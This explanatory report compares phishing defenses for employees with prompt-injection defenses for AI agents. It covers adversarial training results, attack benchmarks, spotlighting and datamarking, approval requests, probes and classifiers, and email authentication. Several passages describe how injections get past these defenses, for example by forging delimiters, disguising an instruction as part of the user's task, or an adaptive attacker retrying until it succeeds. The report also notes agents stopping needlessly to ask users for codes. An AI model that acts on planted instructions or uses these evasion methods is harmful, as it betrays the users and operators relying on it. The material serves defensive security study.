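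token score = log [ *p*(token | told to ignore the injection) / *p*(token | told to obey it) ]

A token scores about +1.4 if it is four times as likely under the instruction to ignore the injection as under the instruction to obey it, and about −1.4 if the reverse is true. The software adjusts this score and adds a small multiple of it to the overall score for the attempt. If the agent handles most of an email correctly but goes wrong at one step, the correction can fall mainly on that step.

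With the full method, Qwen3-4B finished 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before training, and Llama finished 40, compared with 39. The much more capable Qwen3.6-27B dropped from 91 to 90 with the full method and to 82 with SecOPD. Training therefore need not seriously damage an agent's usefulness, at least when nobody is attacking it. During adaptive attacks, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task on 97.5% of the pairs without the training and on 87.5% or 90% with it, depending on the search.

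He and colleagues also measured what each part of the training contributed. They tested Qwen3-4B with a static attack that imitates the markers in a model's input:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Attack success rate | User's task finished during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 46.2% | 31.9% |
| Single reward for each attempt | 3.6% | 45.5% |
| Reasoning questions added | 2.4% | 56.9% |
| Token scores added as well | 1.4% | 58.1% |

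Most of the protection came from ordinary reinforcement learning on a varied set of attacks. The additions reduced the attack success rate a little further, but they mainly helped the agent get more of its work done.

### Commercial models and newer attacks

The effect of training is harder to isolate in the large commercial models that most people use, because outsiders cannot test a version without that training. They can, however, compare how different models do on the same attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the company behind the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed.

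The benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses other tools or operates a computer through its graphical interface. A successful injection could make the agent leak private data, destroy files or send money. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its competitions, choosing ones that had worked on several models.

An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% against the earlier Claude Fable 5. For the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the chance was 9.2%, and for most of the others it was between 24% and 53%. Almost all the remaining risk for Fable 5.1 was in operating a graphical interface, where the attacker's chance was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

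Anthropic's safeguards sometimes pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when the request appears to involve a cyberattack. This happened in 23% of the test runs for Fable 5.1. The older model failed once in 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 itself failed four times in 5,471, so the switch to the older model doesn't explain the low score.

Judging by these scores, models have improved considerably. In an earlier Gray Swan test, reported by The Decoder, strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 within ten attempts in 33.6% of cases, and attack success rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. On the newer benchmark, the success rate against Fable 5.1 within ten attempts was 0.7%. But the two tests used different attacks, which may explain some of the difference.

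The gaps between companies suggest that resistance depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable the model is. Anthropic's own results also suggest this. The company tested browser agents in 110 environments that it had kept out of training, with additional safeguards turned off. Attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 0.28% against Claude Sonnet 5, even though Fable 5.1 is the more capable model. However, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came after its safeguards had passed the session to an older model. These comparisons can't show how much of the resistance came from adversarial training.

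A low benchmark score is also weak evidence of how well a model resists an attacker who concentrates on it. The benchmark is a static test that replays attacks people developed against other models. Anthropic leaves out any model that a recent competition targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it.

Adaptive tests of the same models gave mixed results, which suggests that resistance to attack in one setting does not guarantee resistance in another. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the test scenarios themselves and gave it 200 attempts at each. In 14 scenarios with a graphical interface, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. The attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.18% to 3.57% when the model had to act without reasoning first. In coding, a stronger version of the attacker succeeded at least once in nearly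 every scenario.

Gray Swan tested Opus 5 twice, which gives a rare chance to check whether a model's resistance decays. In July 2026, the attack success rate was 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September, the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. More than the attacks changed between the two tests, so the rise is not clear evidence that resistance faded.

But three things changed. The September report included 670 new attacks, more than a third of the total. It also included nine more scenarios, which may be harder. If the benchmark averages its scenarios equally and Opus 5 still scored 2.0% on the 28 older ones, a score of 13.5% on the nine new ones would account for the whole rise. Finally, the September tests were the first to allow safeguards to pass requests to an older model. This seems the least likely explanation, since the older model did no worse than Fable 5 on the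 requests it took over (1.13% against 1.43%), but Anthropic gives no such breakdown for Opus 5.

The rise therefore suggests decay but does not establish it. A cleaner test would run the old and new attacks on the same scenarios, under the same conditions, against an unaltered model.

Even if newer attacks caused the whole increase, Opus 5 remained harder to attack than the best model from another company, and Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the same September benchmark. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November. A developer may be able to replace models faster than attackers find more attacks that work on them, but that would not protect a company that keeps running an old model.

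## Whether warnings and requests for approval work

A warning relies less on an employee's memory than training does, because it appears with the email it concerns. Lain and colleagues also tested warnings in the 15-month trial where embedded training failed, and got much better results.

A randomly chosen third of the employees saw a short notice above each simulated phishing email, saying the email looked suspicious. Another third saw a longer notice that also gave reasons, such as a link whose visible address did not match its real destination. The rest saw no notice and clicked 3,964 times, on about 10.1% of the emails. Employees with the short notice clicked 1,427 times (3.6%), and those with the longer one clicked 1,289 times (3.3%). The difference between the two notices was small enough to be due to chance. A short notice therefore prevented six or seven clicks per hundred emails,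 compared with perhaps one or two for embedded training.

The study tested warnings under close to ideal conditions. Employees received a simulated phishing email only about once every two months, and the company put the study's warnings only on those emails, so the warnings were never wrong. In ordinary use, a mail filter adds warnings to emails that look risky but not risky enough to block, and some of those emails will be legitimate. Employees would then see more warnings and have less reason to believe them.

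### What makes people heed a warning

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) watched 60 people in a laboratory buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own accounts. The participants thought the study was about shopping. After each purchase, the researchers sent them a fake message about an order, and most people who followed the link in it saw their browser's phishing warning.

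Firefox's warning dimmed the page and made users choose between leaving and continuing. None of the 20 people in that group entered their login details. Internet Explorer's full-page warning also required a choice, but nine of the 19 people who saw it entered their details. Internet Explorer also had a passive warning, a small box that offered no choice and disappeared if the user was already typing. Nine of the ten people in that group entered their details, as did nine of the ten in a group that had no warning. The groups were small, and people used the browser they already had, so they were not randomly assigned to groups. But those problems could hardly explain the gap between none of 20 and nine of ten.

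Interrupting people was clearly necessary, but the result for Internet Explorer's full-page warning shows that it was not always enough. Half of the people shown that warning thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those shown Firefox's. The Internet Explorer warning closely resembled the page the browser showed when a website's security certificate had expired, which is usually harmless. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Across the study, people who recognized a warning were much more likely to ignore it.

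Some people were protected without understanding the danger. Of those who heeded a warning, about a third still believed the emails came from Amazon and eBay. Two participants closed the warning page four or five times without reading it and concluded the website was broken. They were safe because the browser blocked the phishing page unless they chose to continue.

Habituation, the weakening of a response through repeated exposure, begins very quickly with warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings, and found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time someone saw the same one. People habituated less to a warning that kept changing its appearance. Habituation can also spread from one warning to another. Egelman and colleagues cite an experiment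 with Windows dialog boxes in which people learned to dismiss a warning without reading it, then did the same with a similar one in a different situation.

Laboratory studies can make people seem more careless than they are, because participants feel safe and want to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013) avoided this in *Alice in Warningland* by collecting data on 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed during normal browsing. Users continued past only 9.1% of phishing warnings in Firefox and 18.0% in Chrome. But when the browser warned that it could not verify a website's certificate, they continued past 33.0% of warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

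The two kinds of warning differ most in accuracy. The browsers' list of phishing sites contained almost no mistakes, while certificate warnings often result from harmless websites that are badly configured. Certificate warnings were also about 43 times as common as phishing warnings in the Chrome data. Chrome users dismissed the most common certificate error more often and more quickly than other certificate errors, as they would if they had become habituated to it. They may also have been right to dismiss many of these warnings, but they were still practicing a response that would be dangerous in a real attack.

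Where a warning appears matters too, as does what the reader has to do to get past it. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (Petelka, Zou and Schaub, 2019) tested both in an online experiment with 701 people. Participants had to report whether the links in ten emails worked, and three of the emails contained a phishing link. In some versions, the researchers disabled the original link, so participants could continue only by clicking the real address shown in the warning.

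| Warning | Phishing links clicked |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Banner above the email | 44.0% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Beside the link, appearing when the pointer reaches it | 30.4% |
| Beside the link, always visible, original link disabled | 15.6% |
| Full page in the browser after a click | 11.8% |
| Beside the link, appearing when the pointer reaches it, original link disabled | 8.7% |

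The percentages are all high because the participants' job was to test links. The task may also have made the full-page warning look more effective than it is, since someone who saw it could report that the link did not work. The comparisons between the other versions are more reliable. Moving the warning from the top of the email to the link helped, and disabling the link helped more. *Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 1,320 people. Disabling the link also worked better than making people wait before they could click, and doing both worked best.

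A disabled link probably helps by making people look at the real address rather than by adding effort. Akhawe and Felt found little sign that effort alone deters anyone. Getting past a phishing warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users proceeded about twice as often. Additional explanation doesn't seem to help much either. Users opened the link to more information on just 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings. This fits the 15-month trial, in which detailed notices did hardly better than short ones.

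The notices in that trial prevented most clicks, even though they did not block anything and did not appear beside the link. They were rare and always right, which may have made up for their modest design. Many companies put a banner on all mail from outside, so employees see it constantly, usually on harmless mail, and it does not identify anything in particular as suspicious. An employer should not expect such a banner to work as well as the trial's notices did.

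### Marking outside text for a model

Developers can give models a similar cue. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways to mark outside text so that a model can tell it from its instructions. The simplest is to put delimiters, such as a pair of symbols, around the text and tell the model to obey nothing between them. In datamarking, software replaces every space in the text with a special character, so a sentence might read "the^invoice^is^attached". The third method encodes the whole text in a format such as base64, which looks like random characters but which capable models can read.

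Datamarking marks the text's origin at every word. The method of Zverev and colleagues similarly marks each data token, by changing the numbers that represent it inside the model, but developers can use datamarking without altering the model.

Hines and colleagues tried these methods on 1,000 documents containing a simple static attack, which told the model to drop its task and reply with a certain keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents without protection, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. An instruction to ignore commands in the document made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo considerably worse at some ordinary tasks because the model sometimes decoded the text incorrectly, but GPT-4 processed encoded text well.

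Models do not learn to ignore these warnings the way people do after dismissing many banners. A model's weights stay the same while it works, so it processes the thousandth marked email as it would have processed the first. During a long task, a large amount of outside text may follow the user's request, so some developers repeat the request after each piece of outside content, a technique known as prompt sandwiching.

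An attacker can contradict a warning given to a model. A phishing website cannot rewrite the browser's warning page, but an injection enters the same context window as the developer's warning, and both affect what the model does. Nasr and colleagues describe early defenses that consisted of a short instruction, such as one disabling web browsing. Attackers got around them by planting an opposing instruction.

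An attacker who knows which delimiters a developer uses can also insert a copy, making the rest of the injection appear to lie outside the marked text, so Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters. The other marks are harder to forge, because software can use a character that never occurs in ordinary text and delete any copies that arrive from outside, or it can encode everything the attacker writes. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in attacking an email assistant, used delimiters with a random ending and replaced the spaces in each email with a random string, so participants could not know the marks in advance.

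Even a mark that nobody can forge only shows the model where the text came from. *PARSE* (2026) points out that spotlighting works on obvious injections but doesn't help when the injection resembles the rest of the document. Every sentence in a marked invoice carries the same mark, whether the supplier or an attacker wrote it.

The model can't solve this by ignoring every instruction in marked text, because it has to follow some of them to complete its task. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to enter a code from the user's inbox to finish changing a password. They found that models trained with earlier defenses against injection sometimes stopped at such steps and asked the user for the code, although the user had told them to complete the task alone. A strict warning to obey nothing in outside text could cause the same problem. If the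 developer allows exceptions for instructions that serve the user's task, the attacker can try to disguise the injection as such an instruction.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that researchers had generally designed spotlighting and similar defenses with static attacks in mind. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always defeated both spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Human participants in the same study produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. These results show that attackers can overcome a simple warning to a model if they can keep experimenting. The version of spotlighting that Nasr and colleagues describe uses delimiters, so the results do not show how well datamarking or encoding would hold up.

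### Security instructions for agents

A developer can also give an agent general advice about security, much as an employer does in a training course. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test of such advice, the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM). 1Password, which made the test, sells a password manager that it wants agents to use, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

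The test has 30 scenarios in which an agent uses simulated email, web and password tools. Most of the traps are ordinary phishing or careless handling of secrets, and only a few are prompt injections. 1Password ran eight models through every scenario three times without special instructions and three times with a 1,200-word document on how to recognize threats. Average safety scores ranged from 35% to 92% without the document and from 95% to 99% with it. The number of critical failures, such as giving a password to an attacker, fell from 287 to 10. (Elsewhere in the article, Meller gives a count of 65 to 2 for six models.)

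In one scenario, a colleague's email linked to a fake Microsoft login page. Without the document, even the safest model, Claude Opus 4.6, opened the link, entered the user's real password and only then pointed out that the address was suspicious. The document told agents to examine a web address before opening it. With that advice, the model warned the user without clicking, and the average score on this scenario rose from 13% to 100%. As with people, the timing of the check made the difference, since the model already knew how to recognize the fake address but had applied that knowledge too late.

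Meller compares the document to security training for employees, but such training changes employees' behavior so little that the results would be surprising if the comparison were exact. Employees have to recall their training while working on something else, whereas the document is in the agent's context window at every step. It is therefore closer to a reminder that arrives just before each decision and never becomes tiresome. Reminders seemed to account for most of the benefit that employees got from failing a phishing test.

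The size of the improvement should be treated with some caution because the same company wrote the scenarios and the advice. The document mentions none of the scenarios, but its rules fit them well. For example, its rule about reading content before sharing it addressed a trap every model had fallen into. Meller gives no figures for how often the advice makes an agent refuse a safe request. The traps were also not adapted to the advice, and few of them contained text meant to override it. The results are good evidence that written instructions can make agents more careful about phishing, but much weaker evidence that they can stop an attacker who writes an injection with those instructions in mind.

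### Asking the user for approval

When developers don't trust an agent's judgment, they can make it ask its user before taking a risky step. An injection can't influence a person in the same way it can influence a model, so the user provides an independent check. But this also leaves the decision to the user, who gets used to repeated warnings.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running any command or changing any file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company later reported that users approved 97% of these requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter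 of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off.

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove that people were careless. Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic replaced one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the share who refused was much lower late in long sessions.

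The decline looks like habituation, but even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command. Firefox users, by contrast, heeded about nine in ten phishing warnings. A browser shows a phishing warning only when there is specific evidence that a website is dangerous, so the warning is a strong sign of danger. A request for approval that appears before every command gives the user almost no information about whether that command is dangerous. If an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the user will approve about 999 harmless requests for each dangerous one, which will appear about every ten days and look much like the others.

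The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk, and did not know the study was about safety. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be obvious. In a real prompt injection, the command might look like a normal part of the task, and the approval request usually shows the user the command but not the web page that led the agent to propose it.

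Anthropic used this study to justify replacing most requests for approval with auto mode's classifier, which stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only six. Also asking people to approve everything would therefore have added very little protection, at least with people as inattentive as these testers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users who have to keep approving steps cannot start a long task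 and leave it running.

People refuse some of what an agent asks them to approve. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to carry out individual steps. Users presumably rejected many of those plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting something different. But the rejections show that users will read a request and refuse it when it comes at a natural point in the work and concerns something they have an opinion about.

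Developers can make requests for approval more like effective browser warnings. In auto mode, the agent mostly asks its user for permission after the classifier blocks an action, so requests are less frequent and usually follow a sign of trouble. OpenAI takes a similar approach in ChatGPT. Most of the attacks OpenAI knows of fail because the model doesn't follow the attacker's instructions. When the software detects that the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent and waits for an answer.

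This kind of request is rare, arrives just before the harm would happen and concerns specific data that the user can recognize. Evidence from browsers and email suggests that people will pay much more attention to it than to a long series of requests about routine commands. But OpenAI does not report how often users approve these transfers, and careful users can still make the wrong choice. In OpenAI's example of an injected email, the planted text described the recipient as an approved compliance system. A user who saw that an employee's name and address were about to be sent to such a system might well consider the transfer legitimate.

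## Whether filtering and reporting stop attacks

A warning leaves the final decision to whoever reads it. A filter can remove that decision by blocking an email before anyone opens it, or an agent's action before it takes effect, but only if the filter recognizes the attack. If it misses a phishing email, one employee's report may still protect colleagues who have not opened the email yet.

### How an email filter decides

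The receiving mail server usually begins by checking where a message came from, because anyone can type a false sender address into an email. Rozema and Davis list the three standards that most of this checking relies on. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of an internet domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that the signing domain approved the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. An attacker could pass both checks with their own domain while displaying someone else's address to the reader. DMARC, the third standard, therefore requires the displayed domain to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to quarantine or reject mail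 that fails.

An attacker's email can pass all three of these checks because they verify only which domain sent it. The attacker can register a domain that looks like a supplier's or use a hijacked account. In HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), Scott Currie, who runs information security at UC San Diego Health, gives the example of a compromised business partner who emails asking for banking information related to an invoice.

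The filter next checks reputation by comparing the sending server, the domain and any links with blocklists of known attackers and records of past behavior. This check is quick, but a newly registered domain has no record. A content classifier then examines the wording, the technical headers and the attachments for signs of fraud. Lain and colleagues note that companies often make these filters permissive to avoid blocking legitimate mail.

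The last check happens after delivery. An attacker can link to a harmless page, wait for the email to pass the filter, and then replace the page with a fake login form. Many companies therefore use a gateway that rewrites each link to go through the gateway, which inspects the destination when someone clicks.

### Small error rates and large numbers

UC San Diego Health, where Ho and colleagues ran their training trial, has about 23,000 employees and receives about 30 million emails a month, half of which its gateway blocks. HealthTech notes that even a 99.9% success rate could let through roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails, or 0.1% of about 15 million. The 99.9% is an illustration, and measured rates are hard to find. The filter in the Dridex case stopped 97.2% of the emails, but that was a single campaign. At that rate, the hospital's employees would receive about 430,000 unwanted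 emails a month, or about 19 each.

Most unwanted email is ordinary spam. But if one in ten of the 15,000 were phishing, and employees clicked on those as often as they clicked on the hospital's simulated emails (12.7% on average), they would click on about 190 every month.

The obvious remedy is a stricter filter, but false alarms make that expensive. Suppose the 15 million delivered emails include the 15,000 malicious ones, so that one in 1,000 is an attack. A second filter catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate emails. The share of its alarms that are real is:

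(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

The filter would block 14,850 malicious emails and about 150,000 legitimate ones, some of which might concern patients. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% before even half of the blocked emails were malicious.

A single long task can be enough to cause the same problem for agents. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless web pages and files, and an agent reads 500 of them during a task. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. If every alarm stopped the agent, many users would probably turn the filter off, just as many users of Claude Code turned off its requests for approval. Developers can instead use an alarm to change how the model behaves, as Anthropic did in its browser extension, so that a false alarm does less harm.

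### Filters around an agent

A developer can filter both what an agent reads and what it does. The browser extension's classifiers scanned all untrusted content entering the model's context window for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive parts of web pages. Anthropic's newer products use what it calls probes, which inspect each tool call's result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode adds the classifier that checks the agent's actions, so an injection has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

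A filter does not guarantee much protection. In 2025, Anthropic tested the browser extension against an adaptive attacker that could make 100 attempts in each environment. The extension's original safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%, and the pattern was similar for three other models. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and the response to detected attacks, so better detection may not account for all of the gain.

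The most detailed results for newer models come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions in September 2026. All the models in the table reasoned before acting.

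| Attacker and model | Attack success rate without probes | Attack success rate with probes | Scenarios breached without probes | Scenarios breached with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Shade, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Original Shade, Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
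| Stronger Shade, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the probes blocked roughly four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they did much less to stop an attacker who kept trying. With the probes, the original attacker still breached 18 scenarios for Fable 5.1, where it succeeded on average about once every 22 attempts. Against the stronger attacker, the probes completely protected only two more scenarios for Fable 5.1 and none for Opus 5.

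Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know exactly how their target is set up, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. But the test favored the probes in one respect, since the original attacker could not adjust to them during the test. Attackers who could adjust beat most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter that passes apparent cyberattacks to Opus 4.8 did so with 95% of the requests in the original test. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter had therefore created much of the risk that the probes then reduced, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Opus 5 probably looked better in July because the tests did not yet include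 the switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.56% without probes and 0.18% with them at that time.

The probes helped Sonnet 5 least, although it was the hardest of these models to attack without them. If the model and the probes failed independently, the probes should have removed about the same proportion of successful attacks for every model. The few attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5 may have looked the least like injections, so the probes missed them as well. If so, adding a second filter would protect less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests.

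Probes were also less effective when the agent operated a graphical interface. In the July tests of Opus 4.8, they cut the attack success rate by about 70% in coding, but by less than 30% in graphical tasks, from 7.14% to 5.11%. The number of graphical scenarios breached rose from seven to eight of 14, probably by chance. Instructions may be harder to detect in a screenshot than in text.

The best results come from agents that browse the web. Anthropic tested auto mode on these agents with both kinds of filter. Professional red-teamers prepared attacks in 129 environments, and each model faced ten attempts per environment.

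| Model, reasoning before acting | Attack success rate without safeguards | Attack success rate with auto mode | Environments breached without safeguards | Environments breached with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more than eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. With auto mode, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against Opus 5. Good filters may therefore matter most to companies still using an older model. In September's version of the test, auto mode again reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5, from 2.09% to zero.

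Zero successes in 129 environments is compatible with a breach in up to about 2% of similar ones. The red-teamers developed the September attacks against Opus 4.7 before the company applied them to newer models, so an attacker who could practice on auto mode itself might do better. The comparison removed both filters at once, so the results don't show which one stopped the attacks. Anthropic's product for office work, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, so switching on auto mode would help its users less than the table suggests. None of these tests measured false alarms, so we can't tell how much legitimate work the filters interrupted.

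### Detecting a lie without context

Some companies sell "AI firewalls", filters that sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary. OpenAI thinks these usually miss fully developed injections, because recognizing one is as difficult as detecting a lie, "and often without necessary context". To recognize the email to ChatGPT as an attack, a filter would need to know whether the company really had the compliance system the email mentioned and whether the apparent colleague had written it, but the text contains neither fact.

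OpenAI gives no figures for how often filters miss such attacks, and the probes in the Shade test blocked most of the attacks that would have worked. The two findings are compatible because an automated attacker produces thousands of injections, many of which may contain obvious commands, while the email to ChatGPT was carefully written office correspondence. A filter could catch most injections and still miss the best ones, which a capable attacker would choose to send.

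OpenAI's argument is weaker against a filter that examines actions, because such a filter can compare what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do and where the data would go. In the ChatGPT example, it could decide whether the user had asked the agent to send personal details to an outside address without knowing whether anything in the email was true. Anthropic's experience with Apollo Research's attacks is consistent with this, since its classifier improved mainly by receiving more information about the user's environment.

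Even an action filter would have trouble when the user's task calls for the harmful action, as when an agent pays an invoice with a false account number. Employees can guard against such fraud by checking with another source. According to HealthTech, the Maryland hospital group Luminis Health trains its staff to call a colleague's old number, or check by email or Microsoft Teams, when a text claims to come from that colleague's new phone number. An agent could similarly compare an invoice's account number with the company's own records. The comparison could reveal the false number, unless the attacker has changed the records too.

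### Who wrote the comment?

Email filters avoid part of this problem by checking the sender before analyzing the text. An agent that reads email can use the results of these checks. If a message claims to come from the user's manager but fails DMARC, the software can remove it before the model processes it.

Web pages have no full equivalent. A browser verifies which website a page came from, but not who wrote each part of it. An agent reading the edited Wikipedia article in OpenAI's example would be on the genuine site, as would an agent reading an attacker's comment under a news story or review on a shopping page. Checking the site's reputation doesn't help either, because a site can deserve its good reputation and still carry an attacker's comment.

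A closer equivalent to sender authentication would identify the author of each passage on a web page. Website operators generally know which text their staff wrote and which visitors wrote. They could publish this information in a signed, standard format, and an agent's software could then separate the two before passing the page to the model. This would work widely only if a great many websites adopted the same standard and applied it correctly.

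The labels would also have to stay attached to text when it is copied. Email has had a similar problem. Forwarding can break SPF and DKIM checks, so another standard, ARC, preserves the original results. If one agent reads a page and passes a summary to another, the second agent can't tell which parts came from a stranger unless the software keeps a similar record.

Labels showing who wrote each part of a page would still solve only part of the problem. A model might follow instructions in a correctly labeled comment if the comment imitated the style of a trusted source, as the results of Ye and colleagues suggest. And a user who asks for a summary of product reviews wants to know what strangers wrote. A label could help the agent ignore instructions in a review, but it wouldn't help the agent detect a false review. Until websites provide such labels, it is safest for developers to assume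 that any page visitors can edit may contain an attacker's text, however reputable the site.

### Employees as detectors

An attack that gets past a mail filter reaches many people at once, and some are harder to deceive than others. In a 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues tested how well a company could use reports from employees who spot an attack. They added a button for reporting suspicious emails to the mail program of more than 21,000 employees.

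About 10% of the reports on simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 employees, between eight and 25 would report the email, and the first report would very likely arrive within five minutes. That is somewhat optimistic if only eight employees report it. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25.

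Employees also kept reporting throughout the 15 months, whereas the effect of a failed phishing test seems to fade within weeks. They had a convenient button for reporting. The researchers told some employees the result of every report and others only when they had reported a legitimate email. Employees who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more. HealthTech describes a similar approach at UC San Diego Health, where staff forward suspicious emails to Currie's team, which congratulates them for their caution even if the email is harmless.

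False alarms were common here too. Of the 7,191 real emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. But a false report does much less harm than a false block, because the employee still has the email. A second automatic filter sorted the reports and left 689 for the company's specialists, or about one and a half a day. The specialists changed the filter's classification only 50 times.

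In the last five months of the trial, employees made 918 reports of real phishing emails. Lain and colleagues searched the company's incoming mail for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails. They also found 1,534 emails carrying malware. The reports could therefore have helped stop many more emails than employees reported. The researchers did not measure how many clicks this would have prevented.

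How well reporting stops attacks depends on whether the reports come before the clicks. In Rozema and Davis's trial at the financial technology company, someone reported the simulated email before anyone clicked on it in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. Training did not significantly improve these rates.

A simple model may explain why the figure was near half. If reports and clicks come equally fast, the chance that a report comes first is *r* / (*r* + *c*), where *r* is the share of recipients who report the email and *c* is the failure rate. When equal numbers report and click, the chance is 50%. For a 90% chance, nine times as many people would have to report as click. The model is rough, and the trial spread its emails over three months, whereas a real attacker may send every copy at once.

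A report is still useful after someone has clicked. If clicks arrive at the same pace as reports did in the 15-month trial, a company that removed an email from every inbox half an hour after delivery would prevent 60% to 70% of the clicks. In the same trial, 6% of the employees who took the dangerous action and saw no training page reported the email immediately afterward. In a real attack, such a report would give the company a chance to change a stolen password before the attacker used it.

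### Reporting for agents

Outside researchers do some of this reporting for agents. For example, they reported the email attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI. Companies can encourage such reports with a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live bounty in which participants directly attacked what was then its newest model. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic was still setting up that model's bounty.

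Developers also share attacks. Gray Swan built its benchmark of injections with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. The attacks worked on several models, so developers can learn from an attack found against another company's model. This resembles a shared blocklist, but it is much slower. In September, Anthropic published results based on attacks from the first half of the year, while employees in the 15-month trial began reporting within minutes.

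Alarms from filters could give a faster warning. When a probe flags an email, the developer could search for similar text in what other users' agents are reading, as Lain and colleagues did with phishing emails. Anthropic observes that an attacker can send the same injected email to a thousand inboxes, and copies are easy to search for. But the developer would need permission to examine users' mail and a way to sort through the alarms, most of which would be false. An attacker could also make the copies harder to match by having a model reword each one.

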